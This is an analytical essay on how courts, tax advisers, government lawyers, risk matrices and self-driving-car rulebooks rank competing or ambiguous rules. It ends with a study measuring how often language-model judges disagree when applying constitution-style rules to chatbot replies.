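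The court keeps hours and pay together because comparing single clauses can produce a deal that neither side offered. Suppose the old terms offer a 35-hour week for €3,000 a month and the new terms a 38-hour week for €3,400. If a court compared single clauses, the worker would get the shorter week from one agreement and the higher wage from the other, which is 35 hours for €3,400. Comparing the packages avoids this, but then neither is better for every worker, since some would rather have the money and others the three hours. Hourly pay is higher under the new terms, but ranking the packages by hourly pay would assume that the worker wants the extra hours.

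Twenty years earlier, in its Burda ruling of April 1999, the same court held that a job guarantee could not belong to such a package. Employees at the media company Burda had accepted longer hours and less pay in return for protection against dismissal. The court held that job security cannot make up for worse hours or pay, because it is different in kind from working conditions and the two have no common measure. The arrangement was therefore not more favourable than the collective agreement.

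The court has to decide which terms are objectively better, and a worker close to retirement would value the same job guarantee very differently from one with an offer from a competitor. An obvious objection to the ruling is that a worker who expects the plant to close might reasonably give up several hours a week to keep a job, but that choice doesn't show that the trade is better for workers in general. If the guarantee counted, a company could also threaten dismissals and then offer to withdraw the threat in return for almost any wage cut, and the cut would pass as an improvement.

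These cases suggest a trade-off in how finely courts divide the rules they compare. Small pieces usually differ in only one respect, such as the number of days, so courts can rank them, but the pieces they choose may not fit together. Large pieces preserve the bargain but differ in more respects, which makes it more likely that one package is better in some ways and worse in others. Likewise, storage reading A is stricter than D if one looks only at the latest date for deletion, but not once D's minimum period counts too.

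### The milder law for one defendant

If a legislature raises the penalty for a crime, the change does not affect people who have already committed it. If the legislature lowers the penalty, most European legal systems let those people benefit. Lawyers call this principle *lex mitior*, Latin for "the milder law". It requires a court to compare the law at the time of the crime with any later law, up to the time of judgment.

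The comparison is easy when the later law only removes liability. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a change in its BAJI Trans judgment of August 2025. A Slovak lorry driver had been fined over the vehicle's tachograph, a device that records driving times, and a later amendment exempted lorries delivering ready-mixed concrete. An exemption can only help the people it covers, so the difficult questions were about when the milder law must apply. The court held that the principle covers administrative fines that are criminal in nature. It also held that judges hearing an appeal on points of law must in principle apply a milder law that took effect after the ruling under appeal.

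Many countries go further than this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Principle of the retroactivity of the more lenient law* (2024), a research note on 14 member states, found that 12 of them apply the principle to administrative penalties whether or not the penalties are criminal in nature. Italy applies it only to those that are, and Ireland does not recognise it for administrative penalties. Even the 12 differ in what they cover. French courts, for example, leave out disciplinary penalties, while Slovenian courts include them. Judges in much of Europe therefore have to decide which of two laws is milder even in ordinary matters such as traffic fines.

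The European Court of Human Rights faced a much harder question in *Case of Maktouf and Damjanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2013). The court enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the crime. Abduladhim Maktouf had helped to abduct two civilians in October 1993, during the Bosnian war, to exchange them for captured soldiers. The civilians went free several days later. Goran Damjanović had taken a prominent part in beating prisoners in Sarajevo in June 1992. Bosnia's State Court convicted both men of war crimes under a 2003 criminal code. The 1976 code in force during the war defined the crimes in the same way but punished them differently.

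| War crimes | 1976 code | 2003 code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary range | 5 to 15 years | 10 to 20 years |
| Most serious cases | Death, or 20 years instead | 20 to 45 years |
| Lowest sentence for a helper | 1 year | 5 years |

The Bosnian government argued that the 2003 code was milder because it had no death penalty. That is correct if the codes are ranked by their maximum penalties, but the 1976 code is milder if they are ranked by the lowest sentence a court can impose. So neither code, as written, is milder overall.

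The Strasbourg court asked which code was milder for these two men and refused to rank the codes in general. The 1976 code allowed the death penalty only for the most serious war crimes, and it could not have applied to them because neither was responsible for anyone's death. Both had received sentences at or near the bottom of the 2003 range, so the comparison depended on the minimum sentences. Maktouf got five years, the lowest sentence the 2003 code allowed, when the 1976 code would have allowed as little as one. Damjanović got eleven years, just above the 2003 minimum of ten, when the 1976 code would have allowed five. The court found that the 1976 code was "without doubt" milder for them and unanimously held that the Convention had been violated.

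The milder code might differ from one offender to another. From March 2009 the appeal judges of Bosnia's State Court compared the codes case by case. They used the 1976 code for less serious war crimes and the 2003 code for crimes that had once carried the death penalty. Of 21 war crimes decisions up to November 2012, they decided 5 under the 1976 code and 16 under the 2003 code. The old code could therefore be milder for a man who had beaten prisoners but harsher for one who had murdered them.

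Whether the 1976 code and the new code can be ranked depends on whether one compares them as written or as courts could still apply them. The 1976 code provided for the death penalty, which Bosnia could no longer impose after the peace agreement of December 1995. When the Bosnian Constitutional Court rejected Maktouf's complaint, Judge Mato Tadić dissented. He argued that the 1976 code seems harsher only at first sight, because without the death penalty it allows at most 20 years. On this view it is milder for every offender, since its limits are lower for ordinary war crimes and its maximum for the worst ones is only the new code's minimum for them. The Strasbourg judges did not have to choose between the two comparisons, because the death penalty was irrelevant to both men.

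The choice of code had large effects on sentences. Bosnia's regional courts mostly used the 1976 code, and the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe reported in 2008 that the State Court's war crimes sentences were on average almost twice as long as theirs. But a milder code did not guarantee a milder sentence. In two cases, the State Court's appeal judges switched to the 1976 code but imposed the same sentence as the trial judges had under the 2003 code. In a third, they switched to the 1976 code and imposed a heavier sentence.

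This is a problem for the Strasbourg court's reasoning, which its own judges disputed. Both men's sentences fell within the limits of both codes, so nobody could say that they would have been shorter under the 1976 code. The majority thought it enough that they could have been shorter, which meant there was a "real possibility" of a disadvantage. Judge Kalaydjieva agreed that there was a violation but found this argument as speculative as asking whether the Bosnian courts might have acquitted the men. She thought the problem was that two codes were in use together with no rule for choosing between them. Judge Ziemele would have found a violation only because the State Court had not examined which code was milder. On that view, the principle would require courts to compare the codes, whatever the result.

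Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, joined by Judge Vučinić, thought the majority had not been concrete enough because it compared the minimum sentences the two codes allowed. He thought a judge should work out the sentence this defendant would receive under each law and apply the law that gives the lower sentence. He pointed out that a law with a lower maximum can still be harsher if it makes it harder to suspend a sentence.

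Suppose an old law allows up to three years in prison and no suspension, while a new law allows up to five years but lets judges suspend a first offender's sentence of two years or less. A first offender who deserves 18 months would go to prison under the old law but could get a suspended sentence under the new one, so the new law is milder for that person. A repeat offender who deserves the maximum would get three years under the old law and five under the new one. The old law is milder for the repeat offender, so neither law is milder for everyone.

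Pinto de Albuquerque also argued that the judge must compare whole punitive regimes and may not take the best rule from each. In the example, a judge could not combine the old three-year maximum with the new power to suspend. Each regime has its own rationale, and a judge who mixed them would create a law that no legislature had passed. This is the same objection as in the German case, but it leads to a larger unit of comparison. Criminal courts can compare units this large because in the end they compare two sentences for one person. Where both are prison terms, they differ only in length.

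This method is of limited use to someone who has to act in advance. The Strasbourg court knew what the defendants had done and what sentences they had received. A company that sets a storage period before its interviews does not know which applicants will want their recordings deleted and which will need them as evidence. Reading A would better protect the first group, and reading C the second. The company could apply a different reading to each applicant who made a request, but it would have to keep the recordings until it knew what each applicant wanted, and reading A forbids keeping them for more than 30 days.

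German labour law is closer to the company's position. The Bundesarbeitsgericht compares the rules in the abstract rather than by their effect in the individual case, although in 2018 it relied on findings about what the technician had earned. Abstract comparison suits rules that have to govern many people from the outset. But as the old terms' "ambivalence" shows, it leaves more pairs of rules unranked than a comparison made for one person, who may clearly prefer one rule.

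### What happens when neither rule is better

These laws work without a complete ranking because each has a default rule that applies unless the competing rule is shown to be better. The default is the federal rule under HIPAA, the law in force at the time of the crime in the criminal cases, and the collective agreement in German labour law. Lawmakers chose these defaults for reasons that have little to do with strictness, such as the supremacy of federal law, fair warning to offenders and the bargaining power of unions.

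These systems differ greatly in how easily the rival rule can win. A contrary state privacy law prevails if it meets just one of HIPAA's six criteria. An individual German employment contract prevails only if it is better for the worker beyond objective doubt, so ambivalent and neutral terms lose. In the Bosnian case, the government wanted to apply a later law instead of the one in force at the time of the crime, and it lost because there was a real possibility that this would hurt the defendants. In each system, a court that cannot rank two rules can still decide the case without treating them as equally good.

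When neither set of terms is clearly better, the default decides the result, and it need not favour the person the law is meant to protect. The favourability principle exists for workers, yet the German technician lost because of it. If the old Telekom terms had been in the binding collective agreement and the new terms in his individual contract, there would still have been no clearly better package, but the old terms would have stayed in force and he would have kept his days off and his rest breaks.

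The German default still has a good justification. If doubtful terms could replace a collective agreement, employers would have an incentive to write contracts that were hard to compare. A default in favour of the agreement removes that incentive, though it also rules out some contracts that particular workers would have preferred. The opposite default would suit a law meant to encourage individual bargaining.

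An unsettled statute has no such starting point, but the recruiting company could choose one for its agent. Suppose the regulator's guidance adopts reading B of the storage rule, which requires deletion within 90 days. The company tells the agent to follow the guidance unless another defensible reading is stricter in what it permits. A and D are both stricter than B, so the agent would comply with both by storing recordings for 20 to 30 days. C is neither stricter nor milder than B, so the agent would disregard it. The agent would have a definite answer even though no storage time satisfies all four readings.

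But the company would have reached that answer by deciding that applicants who need a recording after a year must go without it. If the guidance had adopted C, the same instruction would have led the company to keep recordings for at least a year and drop the other three readings. The choice of default mostly determines the result, as it did for the technician.

A company's own default also lacks the authority of one enacted by a legislature. If a state law conflicts with a federal rule and is not more stringent, the federal rule overrides it, and a hospital that follows the federal rule acts lawfully. But a company's own default would not make an early deletion lawful if a court later adopted C. Official guidance may reduce this risk but not remove it. HHS had planned to issue advisory opinions on which state privacy laws remain in force, but it dropped the plan in 2000, partly because the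 opinions would not bind the courts. The department assumed that most judges would defer to them, but it could not guarantee that a hospital relying on one would win.

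## How lawyers rate legal risk on a single scale

Lawyers rank uncertain legal positions every day, even when the positions concern different questions. A tax adviser can tell a client that one deduction is safer than another, and a government lawyer can tell a minister that a policy will probably fail in court. The gaps in the ranking of readings still matter in practice, because these scales rank courses of action rather than readings, and each produces a single order by leaving out something that the people affected might care about.

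### The ladder of US tax opinions

In an opinion to a client, an American tax adviser uses one of a small set of standard phrases to express confidence in a *position*, such as claiming a particular deduction. Each phrase indicates how likely the position is to succeed if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) contests it and a court decides. Treasury regulations define "more likely than not" as a chance above 50%. Practitioners assign percentages to the other phrases by convention, and the figures vary somewhat between firms.

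| Level of opinion | Chance of success commonly attached |
|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | About 20% |
| Substantial authority | About 40% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| Should | About 70 to 80% |
| Will | About 90% or more |

The lower levels matter because they affect penalties. A taxpayer who substantially understates the tax due normally owes a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, on top of the tax and interest. A taxpayer with substantial authority for the position avoids this penalty even if the position fails. One with only a reasonable basis can avoid it by disclosing the position on the return. Stricter rules apply to tax shelters, but in ordinary cases Congress lets people file on a reading that will probably lose. Someone following the advice to take the strictest reading could not do this.

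The ladder leaves out how much money is at stake. Suppose a company has a 55% chance of winning on a $10,000 deduction and a 75% chance of winning on a $50 million one. The larger deduction ranks as safer, but at a 21% tax rate, the company's expected loss is about $945 in tax on the small deduction and about $2.6 million on the large one.

Tax also suits a single scale unusually well. The two sides usually dispute how much one owes the other, so the reading that produces the larger bill is stricter, and a taxpayer who pays that bill satisfies both readings. But there are exceptions, such as when it is unclear whether a company's payment to its owner is salary or a dividend. The company can deduct salary but must pay payroll tax on it, while a dividend is neither deductible nor subject to payroll tax. A company that wrongly treats the payment as salary has claimed a deduction it was not entitled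 to, and one that wrongly treats it as a dividend owes payroll tax, so neither reading is stricter. The company could be safe under either reading by paying the payroll tax and giving up the deduction, although neither reading requires it to do both.

### Leaving out the chance of an audit

The IRS audits only a small fraction of returns, so most doubtful positions never reach a court. Section 10.37 of Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS, stops advisers from treating this as a reason for confidence in their written advice. Its old version, *Requirements for other written advice* in the Code of Federal Regulations, barred an adviser evaluating a tax issue from considering the possibility that the IRS would not audit the return, that it would not raise the issue in an audit, or that the parties would settle.

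The Treasury rewrote the section in June 2014. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for written advice*, still bars advisers from considering the chance that a return won't be audited or that an auditor will miss the issue, but it no longer mentions settlement. The difference makes sense because the IRS is more willing to settle when it might lose, so the prospect of a settlement, unlike the chance of avoiding an audit, is partly evidence about the law.

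Tax advisers rate a position as if the IRS will examine it, because the ratings would be nearly useless if they included the odds of an audit. Suppose a position has a 15% chance of succeeding in court and the IRS has a 1% chance of examining it. The taxpayer then has less than a 1% chance of losing, so an adviser who counted the odds of an audit could write a "will" opinion for a position that does not even have a reasonable basis. The same position would also get different ratings for a shopkeeper whom the IRS never audits and a large company that it audits every year.

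### Three ratings for British ministers

British government lawyers also use percentages, but they rate three things separately. According to the first version of their instructions, the *Guidance Note on Legal Risk* (2015), lawyers had been using the same words to mean different things. Some gave percentages, some spoke of a "significant" chance of winning and others used traffic-light colours. The note introduced fixed bands so that a "high" chance of losing would not mean 55% to one lawyer and 90% to another.

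The latest version, the Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (8 September 2026), defines legal risk as the risk that a decision or act is unlawful. Lawyers estimate the chance that a legal challenge would succeed if someone brought one, even when no court is likely to hear the matter. This resembles the American audit rule, but lawyers must also advise on how likely a challenge is and what impact it would have, including financial penalties, delays, damage to the government's reputation and the loss of the decision itself.

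For each of the two likelihoods, "low" means below 30%, "medium low" 30 to 50%, "medium high" 50 to 70%, and "high" above 70%. Impact has the same four labels without percentages. Lawyers must advise that a decision is unlawful if there is no *tenable* argument for it, meaning one that a government lawyer could properly put to a court. If there is a tenable argument, the minister may properly go ahead, even when the government is much more likely to lose than win.

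The bands make lawyers' words easier to compare, but they hide some large differences. A 71% chance of losing gets the same label as a 98% chance, while a 69% chance gets a different one. The lowest category also uses a different test. According to the press release *Attorney General publishes new guidance to support lawyers across government*, a decision is unlawful only where no tenable argument exists for it. But governments with tenable arguments often lose, and the court then holds that the decision was unlawful. The category therefore reflects what a lawyer may argue and leaves out some decisions that the law does not allow.

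The guidance has no formula for combining the three ratings. Suppose, as an invented example, that a minister is considering two policies. One would take £100 a year from each of 20,000 benefit claimants. It has a 10% chance of being challenged in court, a 75% chance of failing if challenged, and a low impact on the government. The other would approve a motorway. It has a 90% chance of being challenged, a 25% chance of failing if challenged, and a high impact. Neither policy is better on all three ratings. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives a 7.5% chance of defeat for the benefit cut and 22.5% for the motorway, so the benefit cut looks three times safer even though it is probably unlawful.

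Whether ministers should reason this way is disputed. Under the guidance, a low risk of challenge is "an important factor in the Minister's decision". Jonathan Jones, who headed the government's legal department when it wrote the 2015 note, thinks this implies that a minister could properly take a decision that is 90% likely to be unlawful if no court will ever consider it (*New government, new legal risk guidance*, 2026). Green (2026), in *When should ministers avoid acting unlawfully?*, objects that much of what governments do will never come before a court but should be lawful anyway. Jones doubts that the new guidance will much change lawyers' daily work.

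The previous version, the Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General’s Legal Risk Guidance* (2024), gave that objection more weight. It required lawyers to assume that someone would bring a challenge. Relying on a merely tenable argument was a last resort, and might be inappropriate if the policy significantly undermined people's fundamental rights, particularly when a court was unlikely to examine the policy. Lawyers also had to consider that a policy might harm people "whether or not they challenge it". The 2026 version contains none of these warnings.

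The missing line about harm matters for the benefit cut because nearly all the examples of impact in the current guidance are losses to the government. A policy that costs 20,000 people £100 each can still be rated low. Jones points out that ordinary citizens often cannot afford to sue, whereas wealthy companies challenge decisions on big construction projects whichever way they go. The odds of a challenge therefore depend partly on how rich the losers are.

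### Combining likelihood and impact in one colour

Many organisations go further and combine likelihood and impact in a *risk matrix*, a grid that gives each pairing of the two a colour or score. Red usually means that action is needed, and green that it is not. Company lawyers use these grids to sort contracts, disputes and regulatory duties, and the grids seem to provide the single ranking that the British guidance lacks.

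*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that scores likelihood from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost certain) and severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). Each number in the grid is 0.4 times the likelihood score plus 0.6 times the severity score. An almost certain but marginal loss therefore scores 3.2, the same as an unlikely catastrophe. Equal weights would rank the marginal loss higher, at 3.5 to 3.0, while weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would rank the catastrophe higher, at 3.4 to 2.9. Wall found no reason given for the original weights, and argues that a matrix cannot measure risk unless it also reflects how much the decision-maker minds each outcome.

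Another problem is that the scores are only ordered labels, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that adding or multiplying them has no defined meaning. The Army's method, for example, treats the step from negligible to marginal as equal to the step from serious to catastrophic.

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). It shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%, and can give a smaller risk the higher rating. Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard for rating hazards. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both happen often enough to get the highest frequency rating. The first leak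 rates as medium because each spill has negligible severity, while the second rates as high because its spill is at least marginal. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

The error arises because the matrix rates the severity of one event, and someone has to decide what counts as one event. If the analyst treated each day's drips as a single spill of 7.5 pounds, the two leaks would look much more alike. Lawyers face the same choice when a company overcharges 50,000 customers by $3 each. They can rate each overcharge as a separate breach of trivial severity, or the whole practice as one $150,000 breach.

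Another of Cox's examples shows how a matrix can do worse than chance. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the size of a risk is their product, and both scales change from "low" to "high" at 0.5. A risk is medium if one rating is high and the other low, and low if both are low. Now suppose that the worst events are the rarest, so that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 rates as medium, and its size is 0.065. One with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.30 rates as low, but its size is 0.135. The matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, because all the medium risks come out below 0.125 and all the low ones above it. Tossing a coin would rank them correctly half the time.

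Better colouring cannot remove the problem. According to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), risks of equal size lie on a curve, because a higher likelihood offsets a lower impact, but the cells have straight edges, so some cells must contain risks from both sides of the curve. Cox asked only that every red risk be larger than every green one, that no small increase in likelihood or impact move a risk straight from green to red, and that the colours be applied consistently at the two extremes. Only one pattern for a three-by-three grid with three colours meets these conditions, with the top right cell red, the left column and bottom row green, and the rest yellow.

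In that pattern, the least likely risks are always green, however severe. If each scale is split into equal thirds, a 30% chance of the worst possible loss has a size of 0.30 and is green, while a 40% chance of a loss 40% as large has a size of 0.16 and is yellow. A legal department using this grid would pay less attention to a 30% chance of losing its licence than to a 40% chance of a moderate fine.

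Matrices may still be useful when the risks are very unequal. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) used Canadian data to test a matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry. The more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, which is the condition Cox worried about. The matrix still correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones, although the low category covered risks that differed a thousandfold. It made errors only when they added invented data points that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

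People also have trouble reading risk matrices. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total and found that matrices were not always better than plain text.

The most important limitation for legal risk concerns who bears the loss. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment techniques, which warns that matrices make it hard to combine or compare different kinds of consequence. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows one grid for several kinds of loss if a common measure, such as money, covers them all. A company that puts its own fines and its applicants' lost evidence in one grid must therefore first decide how much weight to give each, and the resulting colour will not show what it decided.

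### How accurate lawyers' estimates are

Each of these scales depends on someone's estimate of the odds. US Supreme Court cases are a good test of such estimates because the Court often takes questions on which lower courts have disagreed. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) asked 83 legal experts to predict decisions from the term that began in October 2002, before the Court announced them. The experts were right 59% of the time about whether the Court would uphold or overturn the lower court's decision. A simple statistical model that used six general features of each case and no legal reasoning was right 75% of the time.

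Lawyers know their own cases better than outside experts do, but they also represent one side. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers with cases heading for trial to name the minimum result they would count as a success and estimate their chance of reaching it. On the whole, the lawyers were overconfident. Experienced lawyers estimated no better than new ones, and asking some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail did not improve their estimates.

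Mistakes can also rank differently depending on whether one measures their frequency or their cost. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) compares trial results with the last settlement offers in 2,054 civil cases. Plaintiffs would have done at least as well by settling in 61% of the cases, and defendants in 24%. But the average mistake cost plaintiffs about $43,000 and defendants about $1.1 million. Clients as well as lawyers make these decisions, so the figures don't isolate the lawyers' forecasts.

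There is less evidence on whether lawyers agree with one another about the same case. In an experiment that Gerald Williams described in *Legal Negotiation and Settlement* (1983), pairs of practising lawyers in Des Moines, Iowa, negotiated the same injury claim and reached settlements ranging from $15,000 to $95,000. Some of that spread must reflect bargaining skill rather than different views of the law. Wall adds that people attach very different meanings to words for likelihood, which was the reason for the British percentage bands. Even when the bands lead two lawyers to mean the same thing by "high", they may still choose different percentages.

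How much such disagreement matters depends on which courses of action the lawyers are comparing. In the case of the interview recordings, deleting them after 25 days breaches only reading C, while keeping them for 60 days breaches C and one other reading. The 25-day course is therefore at least as likely to be lawful, whatever probabilities the lawyers assign. Storage for a year complies only with C, so its ranking against the 25-day course depends entirely on how likely C is to prevail. A lawyer who gives C a 10% chance would put deletion after 25 days at 90%, the level of a "will" opinion, and storage for a year at 10%. A lawyer who gives C a 70% chance would put deletion after 25 days at 30% and storage for a year at 70%, the level of a "should" opinion.

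## Experiments with machines given competing or ambiguous rules

A lawyer who can't rank two options can describe both and let the client choose, but a self-driving car has to take some path within a fraction of a second, even if every path breaks a rule. Its designers must therefore decide in advance how the rules rank, and some have published their methods. Researchers have also begun to test language models on vague rules and on rules that get in the way of a task.

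### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the system that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used in its vehicles. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, and zero means full compliance. A speed rule might multiply the time the car spends above 45 km/h by how far it exceeds that limit. A collision rule might score the energy that reaches human bodies, so the car still brakes when it can't avoid a crash. The system doesn't rule out any outcome completely, because sometimes all the available outcomes are bad.

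A *rulebook* gives some rules priority over others, but may leave some pairs unranked. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which *y* scores worse. If every pair of rules is ranked, paths are compared the way a dictionary orders words, by the top rule first and by the next only if they tie. If no pair is ranked, the comparison is the same as dominance. Censi and colleagues prove that it is transitive whatever the priorities, so it never goes in a circle.

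In their main example, an obstacle stands in the car's lane and the car can take one of four paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rule against being blocked has the highest priority and the preference for short paths has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, and neither has priority over the other. Path a is the worst because all the others get past the obstacle, and c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise the same. But b can't be ranked against c or d, because it stays in its lane but passes too close to the obstacle, while they leave enough room but cross the line.

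If lane keeping takes priority over clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance takes priority, it is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues ran both versions in their planning software with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The car squeezed past within its lane when lane keeping took priority and crossed the line when clearance did.

Both orders keep a last and c ahead of d. Censi and colleagues prove more generally that adding a priority between two unranked rules never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A company could therefore add the missing priorities between readings one at a time without losing the comparisons it had already made.

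Violation scores are harder to apply to the law. Suppose the recruiting company treats its four readings of the storage rule as four rules without priorities, and scores each storage period by how many days it falls outside the range each reading permits.

| Storage period | A (at most 30 days) | B (at most 90) | C (at least 365) | D (20 to 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 0 | 0 | 340 | 0 |
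| 60 days | 30 | 0 | 305 | 0 |
| 200 days | 170 | 110 | 165 | 140 |
| 365 days | 335 | 275 | 0 | 305 |

If every breach counted as 1 and compliance as 0, 25 days would dominate 60. Counting the days by which each period misses a limit makes the two incomparable, because 60 days comes closer to C's minimum. Even 200 days, which is unlawful under all four readings, becomes undominated. Scoring breaches by size makes sense for speeding, since driving slightly too fast is less dangerous than driving much too fast, but it makes less sense for a duty to preserve evidence, because a recording deleted on day 200 is useless to an applicant who sues on day 300.

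### A crash that the car can't avoid

Censi and colleagues also simulated an emergency on a road with left-hand traffic. They made the planning software register two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the car. One was in the car's own lane and the other was in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second (about 34 km/h) and could brake only moderately, so it needed about 13 metres to stop.

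One rulebook scored every collision by the car's expected speed on impact. The car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake before hitting the oncoming vehicle. Another rulebook put avoiding crashes that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding crashes that others caused. Under that rulebook, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

Swerving is more cautious by one measure because it makes the crash less severe, while staying in lane is more cautious by the other because it avoids blame. Neither score reflects who would be hurt. For example, the impact speed is the same whether the other vehicle is empty or carries a family.

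Censi and colleagues argue that the rules and priorities for safety and liability should come from national or global regulation, after public debate, rather than from engineers.

### How developers reach a total order

The rulebook in nuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, sorted into about a dozen ordered groups. They thought that only human safety's place at the top was fixed and that the order of the other groups was open to discussion. But the planning software needs a total order, so developers add priorities until they have one.

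If two rules have the same rank, developers can merge them by taking a weighted sum of their scores. In a simulated lane change near a junction, Censi and colleagues combined a penalty for changing lanes too late with a penalty for sharp turns. The car's path depended on the weight they gave to the turning penalty.

In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) start with a total order, in which any two rules either rank equally or one outranks the other, so any two paths can be compared. The software looks for a path that satisfies every rule and, if it finds none, relaxes the low-priority rules first. If the most important rules broken by each of two paths rank equally, the software chooses the path with the lower maximum violation score on those rules. In one example, lane keeping and the speed limit rank equally, and a path with a maximum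 score of 0.35 is chosen over one with 0.40.

All these scores run from 0 to 1, so someone must have decided how far over a lane line counts as much as a given amount of speeding. The company faced the same choice when it had to weigh its own losses against its applicants'. The total order comes from the engineers' choice, not from the traffic rules.

### When the outcome is uncertain

Developers can score a path with the original rulebook only once they know what everyone else on the road did. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends the rulebook to choices the car must make beforehand. Each rule gets a *risk measure*, which sums up an uncertain violation in one number, such as its average or its worst case. Each rule also gets a threshold, below which any risk counts as zero. Without thresholds, a tiny difference in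 collision risk would settle nearly every comparison, and the lower-ranked rules would rarely matter.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and this is more likely if the car slows down, because they may think it is letting them cross. The collision score is the square of the car's speed on impact.

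| Path | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if so | Average score | Other rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keep going but move over by a metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Gentle braking makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping the same speed does, but somewhat less severe. Keeping the same speed has the lower average score, while gentle braking has the lower worst case.

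The rulebook puts pedestrians first, then lane keeping, and then traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. Any of the four paths can be best. If the designers tolerate a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should keep going, because that path breaks no other rule. If they tolerate only a smaller chance, the car should move over if they accept a metre's deviation from the lane, and brake hard if they don't. If they look only at the worst case and accept an impact at up to about 48 km/h, the car should brake gently.

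Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every risk measure and threshold. But the extension makes each choice easier to explain. If another path has a lower risk on some rule, the chosen path must have an advantage, in circumstances that could occur, on a rule that doesn't rank below that one.

A company could use the same method to make its attitude to legal risk explicit. It might judge the chance of prison by the worst case and the chance of a fine by the average, with a separate threshold for each.

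### Which priorities people prefer

*ScenicRules* (2026) compares a rulebook with human judgments from Reasonable Crowd, a dataset in which annotators compared pairs of drives. The rulebook disagreed with the annotators' overall preference in about 20% of cases. A typical annotator matched that preference only about 84% of the time, so the rulebook came almost as close to it as an individual annotator did.

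Rulebooks with priorities tuned to each situation matched people's preferences better than a single rulebook. Some improvement was likely anyway, since separate settings can fit the data more closely, but one change is still informative. In a scene where pedestrians came too close to the car, the standard rulebook favoured changing lanes to leave more room. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The tuned rulebook therefore reversed the standard order, ranking predictable behaviour above extra clearance. If people's priorities among driving rules change with the situation, a fixed ranking of legal rules by strictness would probably also fail to match what people want.

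Another approach is to study how people drive. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analyses recorded traffic and finds that drivers broke the rule on safe following distance more than the speed limit, and by larger amounts. It suggests that such data can reveal how important a rule really is. This seems doubtful, because drivers who consider the distance rule very important may still follow too closely out of habit or because they misjudge distances.

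### Model judges with the same rule

Unlike traffic rules, which can be written as scores, many rules for AI systems are sentences that two careful readers may apply differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He and colleagues measured how often language models apply such rules differently. They adapted 56 rules from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Five openly available models then judged whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations complied with each rule, answering yes or no and rating their confidence from 0 to 100.

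The researchers measured disagreement by *entropy*, which is 0 if all five judges agree, about 0.72 if one dissents and about 0.97 if they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. The highest rate of disagreement was 94%, for a rule that a reply must recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

They then tested the five rules with the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations. The judges applied each rule with no guidance and then with each of twelve strategies, including versions of textualism and purposivism, adapted from the principles that courts use to interpret statutes. The table gives the average disagreement without guidance and with the strategy that reduced it most.

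| The reply must | No strategy | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Make few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 |

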